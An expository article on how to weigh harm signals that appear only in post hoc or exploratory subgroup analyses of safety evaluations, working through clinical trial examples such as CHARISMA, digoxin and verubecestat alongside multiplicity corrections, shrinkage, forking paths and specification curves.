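# Judging harm signals found only in post-hoc subgroups and exploratory analyses of safety evaluation reports

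## What an exploratory harm finding is

A safety evaluation compares people who received something, such as a drug, a vaccine or access to an AI system, with people who did not, to see whether the recipients fared worse. Its planners choose one main comparison before they see any results. Afterwards, they or their critics may split the data into subgroups, such as by sex, country or type of task. An exploratory harm finding is an apparent harm in one of these subgroups that the main comparison did not show. It is only a harm signal until someone tests it on different data.

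CHARISMA, a heart trial published in 2006, left reviewers with a finding of this sort. Its investigators randomly assigned 15,603 patients to clopidogrel (a drug that hinders clotting) plus aspirin, or to aspirin alone. Over the whole trial the two arms did not differ significantly in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths taken together. The investigators also split the patients into "symptomatic" ones, with evident disease of the arteries, and "asymptomatic" ones, with risk factors only. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) summarised the two groups for its readers:

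| Slice and outcome | Clopidogrel plus aspirin | Aspirin alone | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic: main outcome | 6.9% | 7.9% | 0.046 |
| Asymptomatic: main outcome | 6.6% | 5.5% | 0.20 |
| Asymptomatic: cardiovascular death | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.01 |
| Asymptomatic: death from any cause | 5.4% | 3.8% | 0.04 |

The asymptomatic subgroup included 3,284 people. If the arms were of equal size, the third row corresponds to about 64 deaths in one arm and 36 in the other. A reviewer has to decide how to interpret those 28 extra deaths in a trial that found no overall difference.

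### Reading the numbers in a row

The 0.01 beside the cardiovascular deaths is a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this wide if the drug made no difference to these patients. The chance that this finding is a fluke may not be 1%, because it also depends on how likely the harm was beforehand and how many other rows somebody looked at. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05.

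A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Intervals built this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. For the main outcome in asymptomatic patients, the relative risk (the rate in one arm divided by the rate in the other) was 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.59. The data therefore fit anything from a 9% reduction in risk to a 59% increase, so "no significant harm" is very weak reassurance here.

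Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. If the combination really raised the rate of the main outcome from 5.5% to 6.6%, a trial the size of CHARISMA would detect the increase about 82% of the time, but an analysis of the asymptomatic patients alone would detect it only about 26% of the time.

A false positive is a signal of a harm that does not exist, and a false negative is a real harm that the analysis misses. If a product has no effect in any of 100 slices, about five will still show a significant difference at the 0.05 threshold, half of them in the harmful direction. If the harm just described were present in 100 slices the size of CHARISMA's asymptomatic group, tests would miss it in about 74 of them.

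### Planned and still exploratory

A confirmatory analysis is meant to settle a question, using data and a method that the investigators fixed before they saw results, while an exploratory analysis is meant to find questions. Whether an analysis is prespecified or post hoc depends instead on when it was chosen. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, call a subgroup analysis prespecified if the investigators documented it, including the outcome, the trait that divides the patients and the statistical test, before looking at any of the data. A post hoc analysis is chosen later. People confuse the two distinctions because every confirmatory analysis has to be prespecified, but many prespecified analyses are not confirmatory.

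The extra deaths in CHARISMA's asymptomatic subgroup are an exploratory harm finding. The investigators had named the subgroup in advance, but nobody had predicted extra deaths in it, and the researchers who later examined those deaths described them as unanticipated. They also found that, although the subgroup was named in advance, it was unclear who belonged in it, because 995 of its 3,284 "asymptomatic" patients had already had a cardiovascular event and the label fitted only the other 2,289.

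*Modulating delirium through stimulation (MoDeSt)*, the protocol for a trial of electrical brain stimulation after surgery, plans subgroup analyses by age, sex, type of surgery and baseline cognitive function, and labels them all exploratory. Wang and colleagues describe a trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women. The investigators planned 60 subgroup analyses and warned that up to three would reach significance by chance.

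The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, tells its assessors in *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) that listing a factor for later analysis does not count as declaring a particular interest in it. Investigators show that interest by building the factor into the randomisation, or by arguing beforehand why the effect might differ. Hemmings and Koch (2019), two statisticians with long experience of drug regulation, likewise discuss subgroup analyses that a sponsor plans from the start but keeps outside the confirmatory testing. In *Commentary on: Subgroup analysis and interpretation for phase 3 confirmatory trials*, they describe these analyses as a check that the average result holds across the patients. In *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Roes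 and Wittes, 2023), Roes, who works on drug assessments for EMA, thought most subgroup analyses were exploratory in the end. Wittes passed on a colleague's warning that prespecifying many hypotheses amounts to prespecifying none.

The post hoc version is easier to recognise, at least when investigators disclose it. In 1997, a large trial of digoxin, an old heart-failure drug, found no effect on overall mortality. Other researchers later compared the sexes among its 6,800 patients, 22% of whom were women. *Is Digoxin Harmful in Women with Heart Failure?* (Zepf, 2003) reported this re-analysis to family doctors. Women on digoxin died at an adjusted rate 1.23 times that of women on placebo (95% interval 1.02 to 1.47), and men showed no increase. Often a reader cannot tell which kind of analysis a report contains. Wang and colleagues checked 59 trials with subgroup analyses in one year of the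 *New England Journal of Medicine*, and for 40 of them could not determine whether any of the analyses were prespecified or post hoc.

### Harm in one slice, and a difference between slices

Evidence that asymptomatic patients did worse on the drug doesn't establish that the drug affects them differently from symptomatic patients. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and it needs its own test. Wang and colleagues say it is a common mistake to claim a difference because the result was significant in one subgroup and not in the other. In 15 of the 59 trials they reviewed, investigators claimed that the treatment worked differently in different patients, but in only four was the claim clearly based on a significant interaction test.

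In CHARISMA, the relative risks for the main outcome were 1.2 in asymptomatic patients (p = 0.20) and 0.88 in symptomatic patients (p = 0.046). Each p-value tests the effect within one subgroup, not the difference between the two. Dividing the first relative risk by the second measures that difference and gives a ratio of 1.36. Combining the uncertainty of the two estimates, worked back from their published intervals, gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.00 to 1.86 and a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence that the subgroups differ is borderline.

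The two kinds of evidence can also point in different directions. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) describes MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol in 3,991 patients with heart failure. The trial stopped early because the drug was saving lives. The American regulator then did a post-hoc comparison of patients in the United States with patients elsewhere. Outside the United States, the death rate on metoprolol was 0.55 times the rate on placebo. Inside, it was 1.05 times, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.56. The interaction test gave p = 0.003, which is strong evidence that the drug's effect differed between the two groups. It is not evidence that metoprolol harms Americans, because the American result is compatible with both a sizeable benefit and a sizeable harm. According to the drug's American label, it is not known whether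 the difference is real.

Interaction tests often miss real differences between subgroups. If a trial is split into two equal subgroups, each has half the people, so the typical chance error in its estimate is √2 times that of the whole trial. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the error by √2 again, making it twice the whole trial's. A trial with 80% power to detect an overall effect therefore has only about 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size, and would need four times as many people to reach 80%. EMA accordingly advises assessors who run these tests to use a looser threshold than 5%, and never to rely on them alone to rule out a difference.

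An interaction can also appear or vanish depending on the scale used to measure it. If a product doubles a risk from 1% to 2% in one slice and from 10% to 20% in another, the relative effect is the same in both, and a reviewer who looks only at ratios would report no difference. But the second slice has ten times as many extra injuries per person exposed.

### Slices that form after the study starts

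Random assignment makes the arms of a trial alike, apart from chance differences, in every trait people had beforehand, including those nobody measured. Much of this balance remains when a reviewer looks only at women, because the women were also assigned at random, although EMA warns that small subgroups are more prone to chance imbalance. Random assignment no longer protects the comparison when the subgroup is defined by something that happened after assignment, because the product may have influenced who ended up in it.

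A subgroup defined by heavy use can easily show a false harm, because people who were already troubled may use an app more. Suppose a trial tests an app that has no effect, with 1,000 people in each arm. In each arm, 200 people start out troubled and 30% of them get worse, as do 5% of the other 800, for a total of 100. Suppose also that the app's 250 heavy users include 150 troubled people and 100 others. Fifty of these heavy users get worse, or 20%, compared with 10% of the control arm. The app therefore appears to double the risk for heavy users and to protect the 750 light users, of whom 6.7% get worse.

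The same fault can hide a real harm. If people upset by a product stop using it, the remaining heavy users are those it did not upset. In *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, Hirji and Fagerland (2009) point to heart trials that compare the severity of chest pain in the two arms and usually count only the survivors. A drug that killed the sickest patients would make the remaining group look healthier. Hirji and Fagerland call such subgroups "improper" and complain that researchers who are strict about ordinary subgroups hardly notice them.

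In the digoxin case, for example, researchers followed up the finding in women by grouping patients by the concentration of the drug in their blood. *Sex and Heart Failure Treatment Prescription and Adherence* reports no excess mortality among women with low concentrations and a death rate 1.33 times as high among those at 1.2 ng/ml or above. This may be a dose effect, but the investigators drew the blood one month after randomisation, as MDedge notes in its account of a companion analysis in men. Failing kidneys clear digoxin slowly, so a high concentration can be a sign that a patient was already seriously ill. Patients on placebo have no digoxin concentrations, so they cannot be matched to treated patients on this measure.

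People have sensible reasons to keep asking for these analyses. Schiel, who works on drug statistics at the Norwegian regulator, observes in *Post-baseline sub-groups/-populations* (2022) that the bodies that decide whether to pay for a drug have questions the trial was not designed to answer, such as questions about patients who respond or who switch treatment. She asks statisticians to offer a better analysis instead of just refusing the bad one. One option is to compare the people in both arms who would use the product heavily if they received it. Nobody can observe that group in the control arm, so the answer depends on assumptions that a reviewer must be able to see and vary.

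### Two ways to get it wrong

One mistake is to treat the subgroup finding as established. Wittes describes an early trial in which oregovomab, an antibody against ovarian cancer, had no effect overall. In the high-risk half of the patients, 79% of those on the drug were free of disease at six months, against 39% on placebo (p = 0.04). The investigators then ran a large trial in high-risk patients and found no difference. Wittes had objected at the time that anyone who believed the drug helped the high-risk half also had to believe it harmed the low-risk half, because the evidence for both was equally good. CHARISMA raises the same problem in reverse, since anyone who believes the harm in one subgroup also has to believe the benefit in the other. In *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients*, Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues (1991) advised readers generally to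 disbelieve such reversals, because later studies had usually failed to reproduce them.

The opposite mistake is to write "exploratory" beside the row and move on. Hemmings, in *Subgroup Analyses*, collects the usual excuses: the interaction test was not significant, there were many analyses, nobody had prespecified this one. Each may be true, and in his view none of them alone can dismiss a valid concern. His own cautionary case is panitumumab, a bowel-cancer drug tested in patients at large, whose benefit turned out to depend on whether the tumour carried a mutation in a gene called KRAS. (The lesson there concerns missing benefit more than injury, but a reviewer who waved the slice away would have left patients taking a toxic drug for nothing.)

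EMA also distrusts the excuse about prespecification because of the incentive it would create. If a company could dismiss a finding of harm because it was unplanned, it would do best to plan as little as possible and attribute whatever turned up to chance. EMA therefore does not accept the lack of a plan as a direct argument against a finding. In its draft of the same *Guideline* (2014), EMA said more bluntly that assessors should treat a finding of harm as a signal and examine its plausibility before classifying it as chance.

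Yusuf and colleagues were advising readers on what to believe, while EMA is telling assessors what to do next, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A reviewer can think the CHARISMA deaths were probably due to chance and still want somebody to check. "Exploratory" describes how the question arose, and the same search through a table turns up both real harms and chance findings. The label "prespecified" doesn't help much either when the plan listed sixty subgroups. Most of the available methods were also designed to study benefit. Tanniou and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on subgroup methods and found 19 devoted to whether a treatment effect holds across patients, and none devoted to harm confined to a few of them.

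## How often chance alone produces a harmful-looking slice

Imagine a product that harms nobody, and a reviewer who tests it for harm in k slices that have no people in common. Each test has a probability α of a false positive, where α is the significance threshold, and a probability of 1 − α of correctly finding nothing. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all k tests find nothing with probability (1 − α)^k, and the chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

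1 − (1 − α)^k

If a report tests ten independent slices at the 0.05 threshold and no real effect exists, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate because it describes the whole family of tests, and they call its growth with the number of tests multiplicity.

| Independent slices | Average number of false positives | At least one false positive | At least one that looks like harm |
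|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 72% |

The last column is lower because only half of the false positives point towards harm. A reviewer who ignores apparent benefits can use 0.025 instead of 0.05 in the formula.

Tanniou and colleagues cite a survey of trials that reported between one and 24 subgroup analyses each, with a median of four. Twenty-four independent tests would produce at least one false positive 71% of the time.

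Safety tables run much longer. American rules require companies to present safety data by sex, age and race, and Munsaka's *Subgroup Analysis Findings In Safety Data With No Statistical Power* describes an extreme practice in which statisticians repeat every table for every subgroup. In Germany, the committee that decides which drugs health insurers fund goes further, requiring companies to break side effects down to single symptoms and diagnoses, according to *Exploratory analyses of clinical trial data used for health technology assessments* (Oddens, Agaku and colleagues, 2022). The standard dictionary has 27,308 of those. Most never occur in a given trial, but hundreds of tests can remain, in addition to the analysis choices that nobody can count.

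### Slices that overlap

The formula assumes independent tests. Tests in men and in women are independent because the two slices share nobody, but tests in women and in the over-65s are not, because some people are in both. If half the women are over 65 and half the over-65s are women, the two estimates correlate at about 0.5, and a chance excess of harm among older women makes both slices look harmful.

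Correlation between tests lowers the chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate. For twenty one-sided tests at the 5% level, that chance is about 34% if every pair correlates at 0.5, compared with 64% if the tests are independent. Huque and Röhmel (2010) note in *Multiplicity Problems in Clinical Trials* that the inflation is generally largest for independent tests and relatively small for highly correlated ones. In the limiting case, all twenty tests cover the same people and amount to a single test, so the chance stays at 5%.

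Twenty tests still produce one false positive on average, but the false positives cluster, so many trials have none and a few have several. A reviewer who finds harm in women, in the over-65s and in people with weak kidneys may therefore be seeing the same few unlucky patients three times.

Interaction tests are less prone to this. If women and men include the same proportion of older people, a chance excess of harm among older people raises the estimates for both sexes equally and cancels when the reviewer subtracts one from the other. Interaction tests on unrelated traits are therefore nearly independent, and the simple formula fits them better than it fits tests within slices.

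### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose a report tests five slices and obtains p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.032, 0.038 and 0.30. Without correction, four of the five are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and only the first slice meets it. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive, is never more than the sum of the false-positive rates of the separate tests, so it cannot exceed 5 × 0.01 = 5%, however the slices correlate.

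Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 passes at 0.01 and 0.012 passes at 0.0125, but 0.032 fails at 0.0167, so it flags two slices. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer slices, so simplicity is the main reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

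The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results it flags. The reviewer compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05 / 5, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 / 5, and so on up to 0.05, then flags the largest p-value that passes and every smaller one. In this list, 0.30 fails at 0.05 but 0.038 passes at 0.04, so the reviewer flags four slices, including the one at 0.032, even though it is above its own threshold of 0.03.

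| P-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01: flag | 0.01: flag | 0.01: flag |
| 0.012 | 0.01: no | 0.0125: flag | 0.02: flag |
| 0.032 | 0.01: no | 0.0167: no, stop | 0.03: flag, because 0.038 passes |
| 0.038 | 0.01: no | not reached | 0.04: flag |
| 0.30 | 0.01: no | not reached | 0.05: no |

The error rate a reviewer should control depends on what happens to a flagged slice. If a flag leads directly to a warning on the label, even one false flag is a serious problem, so the family-wise rate is the natural choice. If a flag only leads to a closer look, some false leads are tolerable. A reviewer willing to investigate four false leads to find sixteen real harms could set the false discovery rate at 20%.

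*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, a survey covering 2004 to 2020, found that fewer than 1% of its trials controlled the false-positive rate.

### What correction costs

Slices have little statistical power even before correction for multiple comparisons, which reduces it further. In one German assessment of a lung drug, officials based a decision on 144 of 2,063 patients. Oddens and colleagues point out that cutting the number of patients fourteenfold makes the confidence interval almost four times as wide, because chance error grows with the square root of the cut.

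Suppose a slice has 25 people in each arm, and the product really worsens some score by half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from the average. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the difference between the arms, is √(2/25), or 0.28 standard deviations, so the true effect is 1.77 standard errors above zero. A one-sided test, which looks only for harm, requires an estimate at least 1.64 standard errors above zero when α is 0.05. Estimates follow a bell curve centered on 1.77, so about 55% of them meet that requirement.

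With five slices, a Bonferroni correction lowers α to 0.01, and power falls to about 29%. With fifty slices, α is 0.001, the significance threshold rises to 3.09 standard errors, and power is about 9%. To reach 80% power at that threshold, the slice would need about 124 people in each arm, compared with about 50 at α = 0.05.

For this reason Oddens and colleagues consider Bonferroni unsuitable for side effects and recommend controlling the false discovery rate instead. The Bonferroni bar rises with every side effect tested, so a company that adds forty trivial outcomes to its plan makes the one serious outcome harder to detect. (Whether a reviewer should correct at all when the outcome is harm is a dispute of its own.)

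### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a trial recruits 200 people per arm in each of twenty countries, and each person has a 10% chance of a bad event in either arm. The difference between the arms in any one country has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The worst of twenty such estimates is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true difference. So a product with no effect anywhere will typically appear to cause about 5.6 extra events per 100 people in its worst country, on top of the 10 expected without it.

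Readers usually see that country first because, as Munsaka notes, reports of subgroups tend to feature the largest effects. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) repeats an old joke by the statisticians Senn and Harrell that choosing a subgroup after the results are in is like writing "first past the post" on a betting slip and expecting to be paid whichever horse wins.

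Selecting for significance also exaggerates real harms. In the slice with 25 people per arm, where the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, only estimates above 0.47 reach significance at α = 0.05, and those average 0.70. At α = 0.001, only estimates above 0.87 reach significance, and they average about 1.0, twice the true effect. A stricter correction therefore leaves fewer false positives but makes the estimated sizes of the significant effects less trustworthy.

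Hemmings and Koch caution that the exaggeration holds on average for slices picked out of the data, but may not hold for a particular slice. It should also be a smaller problem when the investigators named the slice beforehand because they had a reason to expect a difference.

### Shrinkage and the case against it

Shrinkage pulls each slice's estimate towards the overall result:

shrunken estimate = w × slice estimate + (1 − w) × overall estimate, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

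Here s is the standard error of the slice's estimate, and τ measures how much the true effects vary between slices. The FDA, the American drug regulator, describes the same weighted average and notes that the overall estimate gets more weight as the evidence of real differences between slices weakens.

A reviewer can estimate τ from the data. Suppose the twenty countries' estimates have a standard deviation of 3.35 points, or a variance of about 11.25. Chance accounts for 3² = 9 of that variance and real differences account for the other 2.25, so τ is 1.5 points. The weight w is then 2.25 / 11.25 = 0.2. If the overall effect is zero, a country's estimate of 6 extra events per hundred shrinks to 1.2. With four times as many people in that country, s would be 1.5 points, w would be 0.5, and the estimate would shrink only to 3.

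Raw subgroup estimates vary more than the true effects because chance adds to the spread. Shrunken estimates are more precise and, on average, don't have this extra spread. Bornkamp, Best and colleagues argue in *Bayesian shrinkage methods* that shrunken estimates would therefore give patients and doctors more reliable information, since results in small subgroups are mostly noise and people focus on the best and worst ones.

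Side effects can be grouped by body system, and shrinkage can use that grouping. In 2004 Scott Berry and Donald Berry published a hierarchical model with three levels: single adverse events, the body systems they belong to, and all the systems together. The model pulls the estimate for each event towards those for its own body system, and each system towards the rest. A rise in nausea is therefore stronger evidence of harm when vomiting and diarrhoea also rise. The model also allows for the drug having exactly no effect on a given event, so it can give a probability of harm for each one. The double false discovery rate of Mehrotra and colleagues uses the same grouping without the model. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg idea twice, first to find body systems that show a signal and then to single events within those systems.

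Hemmings, in *Science Demands Subgroups*, objects to using shrinkage when searching for harm. He calls it "not compatible with signal generation" and welcomes new methods, but "not ones that shrink the problem without regard to existing knowledge". He and Koch object because an analysis that starts by assuming effects are similar is a poor way to find out whether they differ. If one country in the example had received a contaminated batch that really caused 6 extra events per hundred, the formula would still give 1.2. Across all twenty countries, the shrunken estimates would usually be closer to the truth than the raw ones, but not in the country with the contaminated batch.

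Hemmings and Koch would prioritize power over a low false-positive rate when searching for signals, then use plausibility and replication to remove the false ones. They accept shrinkage for describing small subgroups where nobody had reason to expect a difference. They also recommend it for planning a trial to replicate a benefit, because investigators who rely on an estimate inflated by chance will recruit too few people.

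Shrinkage does make an alarm smaller, as the objection says, but it need not change the order in which a reviewer investigates. If all slices are equally large, their ranking stays the same and the contaminated country still heads the list. A reviewer could miss the harm by acting only on shrunken estimates above a fixed level, or because the affected slice is small and so shrinks more than the others. In Berry and Berry's model, shrinkage can strengthen a signal if related events show a similar increase. Reviewers can sensibly use raw estimates to decide where to look and shrunken estimates to guess how large the harm is.

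### Searching freely with the error under control

Reviewers who want to search data freely and still control errors have traditionally searched one part and tested the result on another, which leaves less data for the test. Müller and colleagues present two methods that avoid this split. The user chooses an error rate α and a target, such as a 95% chance of avoiding a certain side effect. Each method then returns a set of patient types, and with probability at least 1 − α, every type in it meets the target. An ordinary subgroup result, by contrast, describes only the subgroup's average, which can hide people at high risk.

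One method fits a regression model and draws a confidence band around the whole curve. The other assumes only that risk moves in one direction as a trait increases, for example that it never falls with age. It first tests whether the youngest patients, who should be the safest, meet the target. If they do, it moves on to slightly older ones, and it stops at the first failure. This stopping rule lets it use the full α at every age instead of dividing α among the tests, as a Bonferroni correction would. The evidence required at each step depends on the target. For a target of 50% and an α of 0.1, five event-free patients out of the first five are enough, as are eight out of nine or 64 out of 100.

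In this use, a false positive is a risky patient whom the method declares safe. Everyone starts outside the safe set and enters it only on evidence, so low power leads to more monitoring instead of a missed harm. But the safety example measures only how often the event occurs in people who took the drug, so it cannot show whether the drug caused the event. (Müller and colleagues extend the approach to differences between arms by estimating an effect for each patient.) Both methods also depend on their assumptions. The method that works upwards from the youngest could go wrong if middle-aged people were the ones at risk. Some assumption is unavoidable because, as Müller and colleagues report, there is a proof that for continuous traits a method valid for every possible pattern of data would often select almost nobody.

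### Verubecestat: the same search in two trials

Reviewers can rarely check how many of a trial's signals were due to chance, because they have no second trial like it. Merck had two such trials of verubecestat, an Alzheimer's drug that blocks production of the protein amyloid-β. *New treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the first randomised 1,958 patients with mild to moderate dementia to one of two doses or placebo, and stopped early because the drug was not working. The second enrolled people at an earlier stage of the disease. After Merck abandoned the drug, Oddens and colleagues analysed the safety data from both trials as the German rules would have required.

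The analysis included 206 comparisons of side effects between drug and placebo among all patients, and 812 interaction tests between subgroups. In the 206 comparisons, a side effect counted as elevated if the 95% interval for its hazard ratio (the rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) lay entirely above 1.

| Analysis | Tests | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, all patients | 206 | about 4 | 31 elevated, 6 of them in both trials |
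| Interactions, first trial | 352 | 18 | 8 |
| Interactions, second trial | 460 | 23 | 18 |
| Interactions in both trials | | | 1 |

Oddens and colleagues based their figure of four expected by chance on 170 of the 206 comparisons; using all 206 would give five. Either way, chance explains only a small part of the 31. Twenty-five of the 31 were elevated in only one trial, which Oddens and colleagues treat as a sign that many were spurious. Ten remained after controlling the false discovery rate.

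The count of 25 overstates the disagreement between the trials, because it includes every side effect that was significant in one trial and fell just short in the other. For suicidal thoughts, for example, the hazard ratio was 1.99 in the first trial (95% interval 1.21 to 3.26) and 1.55 in the second (0.98 to 2.45). These results agree well, and combining them gives a hazard ratio of about 1.74 (1.24 to 2.43), with a p-value of about 0.001. That estimate may still be somewhat high, since it was picked from 31, but the second trial supports the first. *Further analyses of the safety of verubecestat*, a paper on the first trial, reports the increase as a real finding and describes the drug's safety in the second as broadly similar. The result for muscle and joint disorders did not repeat. The hazard ratio was 1.53 in the first trial and 0.87 in the second, a gap too wide for chance to explain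 easily.

The whole-trial analysis found far more harm than chance would produce, but chance could explain the subgroup results. Chance alone should have produced about 41 significant interactions, and the two trials produced 26. The paper's abstract describes these as raised risks in a subgroup, but its results section counts interactions in either direction, so some may reflect less harm in a subgroup. Only one interaction appeared in both trials, a difference between men and women in the drug's effect on dizziness. One match is about what chance would produce. If all 352 tests from the first trial had a counterpart in the second, and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the expected number of matches would be 352 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.9.

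Five of the eight authors worked for Merck, and a sixth had a research grant from the company. The paper argues that payers should stop relying on such analyses, which can lower the value payers assign to Merck's drugs. The Merck physician who led the clinical programme also judged which side effects the drug might plausibly have caused. These interests matter most for the plausibility judgements and the decision to count near misses as failures to repeat. The numbers of tests and significant results are harder to bias, and anyone can recombine the reported hazard ratios.

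Low power also limits what we can conclude from the single match. If an interaction is real and each trial has a 29% chance of detecting it, the figure worked out earlier for an interaction as large as the main effect, both trials will detect it 8% of the time, exactly one 41% of the time, and neither 50% of the time. Of the real interactions that appear in the first trial, 71% will fail to appear in the second. A false one will fail to reappear in the same direction 97.5% of the time. A failure to repeat therefore lowers the odds that an interaction is real by only about a quarter, while a successful repeat raises them nearly twelvefold. Even if twenty of the interactions in the verubecestat trials were real, both trials would on average have detected fewer than two of them.

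## Analysis choices that nobody counted

The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections all require the number of tests run. Oddens and colleagues knew this number for verubecestat because they ran all 1,018 tests themselves. A reviewer usually has less information. An analyst may look at the data, choose an age cut-off, an outcome and a follow-up period that seem sensible, run one test and report one p-value. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this p-value can be badly wrong even if the analyst ran no other test and hid nothing.

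### How one honest test gets an unknown error rate

A p-value depends on data that nobody collected. To calculate one, the analyst imagines repeating the study many times with a harmless product and asks how often the test would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

A p-value depends on which test the analyst would have run on each dataset that could have turned up. The standard calculation assumes the same test every time, with the same subgroup, outcome and exclusions. If the analyst would have chosen differently on seeing different data, that assumption is false, and the p-value no longer gives the chance of a false alarm. The true rate can't be calculated because nobody recorded what the other choices would have been.

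Suppose a product is harmless, and a reviewer looks at a chart of injury rates in four equally large age bands. The reviewer then tests only the worst-looking band for harm, at a one-sided threshold of 0.025. Its result is significant whenever any of the four would have been, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.975^4, or about 10%, the same as if the reviewer had run all four tests and reported the smallest p-value. We can calculate this rate only because the reviewer's rule is simple. If the reviewer might also have merged two bands, or switched from injuries to hospital visits, the rate is higher by an unknown amount.

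Gelman and Loken write T for the test, y for the data and φ for all the analyst's choices:

- T(y; φ), with φ fixed beforehand, is a planned test, and its p-value is correct.
- T(y; φ(y)) is a single test whose details depend on the data. These are forking paths.
- T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, with only the best result reported, is what people call fishing or p-hacking.

When an analyst runs many tests and reports them all, a reviewer can count the tests and correct for multiplicity. With forking paths, the reviewer would need to know how many tests the analyst might have run, and no record of that exists.

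Researchers who hear about forking paths tend to think they are being accused of fishing. They truthfully deny it, then conclude that their test must have been planned in advance. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that this confusion may lead critics to treat honest scientists as cheats, and may lead honest scientists with poor methods to decide that their work is fine because they didn't cheat.

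One of the examples in the 2013 paper is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Their data came from 100 volunteers on the internet and 24 students. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues published a similar study of voting in the same journal in the same year, but compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy combined red with pink, but a result for either color alone would also have fit their theory. In the student sample, nine of the 24 women did not meet the study's inclusion rule.

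Tracy and Beall replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and cited their earlier work as proof. Gelman and Loken believe them, but argue that a single scientific hypothesis ("fertility affects clothing colour") corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and that Tracy and Beall had settled only the scientific one in advance.

Gelman and Loken think researchers who use p-values have to accept criticism for tests they never ran, because a p-value already describes what would have happened with other data. This does seem unfair, and they admit that it is somewhat paradoxical. They have some sympathy with a researcher who replies "we found what we found", but that researcher then has to give up the p-value and weigh the estimate against how plausible the effect was to begin with.

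The argument shows that the error rate is unknown, which doesn't necessarily mean that it is high. According to the paper, multiplicity would matter little if effects and samples were large and measurements were precise. The shirt study had none of these advantages, and most slices in a safety report don't have them either.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much reasonable analysts can disagree. They gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 professional footballers and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Each team chose its own method. The teams then criticised one another's methods, without seeing the results, and could revise their own.

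The teams reported odds ratios, here the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for one with very light skin. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect, all in the same direction, and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as the player's position or height.

The range of estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed. The estimate of 2.93 had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was almost uninformative, and 25 of the 29 estimates lay between 0.96 and 1.48. The teams disagreed more about significance. Two teams estimated 1.28, but one had an interval from 1.04 to 1.57 and the other from 0.77 to 2.13, so only the first could report a significant effect. Another team reported a significant effect with an estimate of just 1.03.

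Neither expertise nor peer ratings of the methods explained the differences between the teams' results. A significant effect was found by 78% of the more experienced teams and 68% of the others, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. P-hacking is also an unlikely cause, since the teams knew that others would inspect their work and had little to gain from a significant result.

Silberzahn and colleagues distinguish this problem from forking paths. They had fixed the question in advance, and two teams could still get different answers without either having looked for patterns first. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the data but not for differences between analysts. If the data had been about injuries to patients instead of red cards given to footballers, a safety report by one of these teams, picked at random, would have had a 31% chance of finding no significant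 harm.

### Running every defensible analysis

A reviewer can't usually recruit 29 teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend a specification curve or a similar method in that case. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, describe three steps:

1. List every analysis that fits the hypothesis, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another on the list.
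2. Run them all and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, marking which choices produced each one.
3. Test whether the whole set of results is more extreme than chance would produce.

They tried it on a study which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They identified five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure a name's femininity, and combining the reasonable options for each gave 1,728 analyses. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the direction the original authors had predicted, but only 37, about 2%, were statistically significant in that direction at the 0.05 threshold. If names made no difference and every test were valid, about 43 would be on average.

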